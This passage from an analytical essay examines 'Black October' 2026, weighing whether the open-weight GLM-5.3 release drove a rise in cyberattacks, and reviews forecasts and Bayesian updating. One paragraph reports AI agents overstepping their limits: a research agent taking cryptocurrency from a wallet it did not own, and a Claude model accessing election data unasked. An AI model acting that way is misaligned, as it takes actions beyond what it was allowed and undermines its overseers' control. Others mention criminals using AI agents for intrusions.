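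- **October 26:** CISA listed the flaws as under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until October 29 to fix them.

If Amazon's date is right, some attackers knew about the flaw four days before the public did. They might have found it themselves, with or without AI, or heard about it from someone who knew. Lorenc's team found it easily, which shows that secrecy offers little protection once many people have capable models, although the team knew there was something to find in PHP.

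Many sites shut down or stopped accepting posts while they waited for the fix. The Internet Archive went offline briefly after seeing attacks. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for the old versions of PHP they were running, then tested their defenses against attacks simulated by models on their own machines. Models that an organization can run itself usually have open weights, so this is one of the clearer signs that open models were used in the October events, in this case by defenders.

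The label "Black October" also covers incidents that involved neither criminals nor open weights. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, includes one in which an OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it didn't own, on a test network where the tokens had little real value. In another, a Claude model accessed public election data in Georgia without being asked. These incidents are evidence about how well developers control their own agents, and they are not consequences of GLM-5.3's release.

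### Who attacked, and with which models

Attackers used AI that autumn. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who used AI agents to break into systems at the edge of company networks and steal data, with people approving the agents' actions. They targeted an estimated 62 organizations. Lake reports that another hacker used ARTEX, an AI agent built for testing defenses, from late September to early October.

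An open model could have contributed to attacks like these. To establish how much it mattered, an investigator who found one on an attacker's computer would still have to show that the attacker could not have carried out the attack with an older open model, or with a closed one after bypassing its safeguards. For GLM-5.3, the comparison would be with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which were already free to download.

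In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Axios reported this on the day Z.ai announced its two-week hold, so the attackers can't have been using GLM-5.3's published weights. They may not have used an open-weight model at all, because open-source agents can also run on closed models.

Wide access to GLM-5.3 is easier to document than misuse. Its Hugging Face page has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which generally need less memory to run. One company's computers may download the same files many times, so the download count doesn't equal the number of users, and most users presumably don't want to attack anyone.

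In November defenders again reported finding large numbers of flaws. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) describes 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and 948 exploits that give an ordinary user control of a Linux machine. OpenAI published these figures while launching a product, and several exploits can use the same flaw. The figures show what defenders can find with a closed model, not how many attacks took place.

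The November evidence about attackers is weaker. VulnCheck did not establish whether the people attacking medical records software that month used AI. The number of exploited flaws appears to have doubled since 2025, but that count covers most of the year and attackers using every kind of tool, so the increase can't be attributed to GLM-5.3.

### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

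Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and supporter of open models, argued in the weeks before Black October that the April warnings had been wrong. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence of much change. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected a clear increase in attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump.

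On October 30, after the PHP flaws and many complaints from readers, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He conceded that he was not a cybersecurity expert and should have said what he meant by "fine". He thought that, for people who had expected no turbulence from AI, the word undersold an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. He still expected people to muddle through. He also pointed out that the Firefox attack works only if a victim visits a page the attacker has set up, so a working exploit is one of several things an attacker needs.

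Some critics told Lambert that nobody in the field had predicted a true disaster. At least one prominent person, Wiblin, had used the word "disaster". But the quotations Lambert chose don't show how many people held that view, and Anthropic's "could be severe" is much weaker than a prediction that infrastructure would collapse.

Mowshowitz's account of the PHP flaws contains a stronger reply. He compares them to Y2K, the date problem that programmers fixed before 2000, and argues that things could have gone very badly if people had not done the work. On this view, a quiet month can mean that defenders succeeded, so Lambert was wrong to treat it as evidence that the danger had been small.

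The reply has its own weakness, because it can explain any outcome. Someone making it can say the warnings were right if disaster strikes and credit defenders if it doesn't. To avoid this, they have to show that defenders did enough to prevent a disaster.

### What the head start changes

Lambert supported a claim about April with evidence from September and October. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nearly five months had passed since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If the model had been released accidentally in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as the defenders, with all of those flaws still there to find.

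Firefox is the best example of the difference this could make. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so nobody can use them against an updated browser. An attacker who had the model in April might have found some of them first.

The head start seems to have helped much other software less. By November, open-source maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If no catastrophe followed even though most flaws were still open, early access can't be the whole reason, which supports Lambert's argument. But that count leaves out companies' fixes to their own products, and a few fixes in very widely used software could matter more than thousands elsewhere.

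An accidental release would have helped more defenders too. Hospitals and small software projects outside Anthropic's program could have searched their own systems, as Saxe wanted. The October events don't show whether they would have done so faster than attackers, because nobody observed a case where both sides got the model at once.

GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect stand-in for Mythos Preview. It came close to Mythos in Anthropic's count of exploits but scored somewhat lower on Epoch AI's broader index. It came out after other strong open models, so it added less to what attackers already had than Mythos would have in April.

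### How much three months can settle

The forecasts overlap more than the argument about them suggests.

| Forecast | Date | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Wiblin: a disaster if criminals or hostile states get Mythos | April 10 | No collapse of infrastructure, but he gave no deadline or measure |
| Chmura: more exploitation of known, unpatched flaws | April 28 | Probably correct, though closed models and other causes may explain it |
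| Saxe: a black market in access to open models | June | Not settled by the October cases |
| Brockman: open models will speed up threats | August 17 | Attacks rose, but no one has measured the share due to open models |
| Lambert: more attacks, but no sudden jump | Early October | Consistent so far, though he did not define a jump |

Chmura, Brockman and Lambert all expected more attacks, so an increase can't show which of them understood the danger best. Wiblin and Lambert disagree, but about words that neither defined. In late October, for instance, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicion that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. Someone could reasonably call that a disaster, but Lambert notes that the industry has a long history of such thefts, which makes this one a poor measure of new harm from AI.

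How much a quiet period should change anyone's mind depends on how soon the warnings implied that harm would come. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a quiet period if the warnings are right ÷ chance of a quiet period if they are wrong)

Suppose someone thinks the warnings are as likely to be right as wrong, and that if they are wrong, the chance of three months without a catastrophe is 95 percent. If the warnings are right but attackers need time to adopt a new model, the chance of three such months might still be 60 percent. Three months without a catastrophe should then lower the person's confidence in the warnings from 50 to about 39 percent. If the warnings meant that catastrophe would come within weeks, and the chance of three such months if they were right was only 10 percent, confidence should fall to about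 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and the people who gave the warnings supplied none that could replace them.

Waiting longer would allow more time to discover slow attacks, but it would also make them harder to trace to this release. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, as they have recently, they should match the closed models of November 2026 between March and June 2027. After that, an attacker who wants a capable open model will have little reason to choose GLM-5.3.
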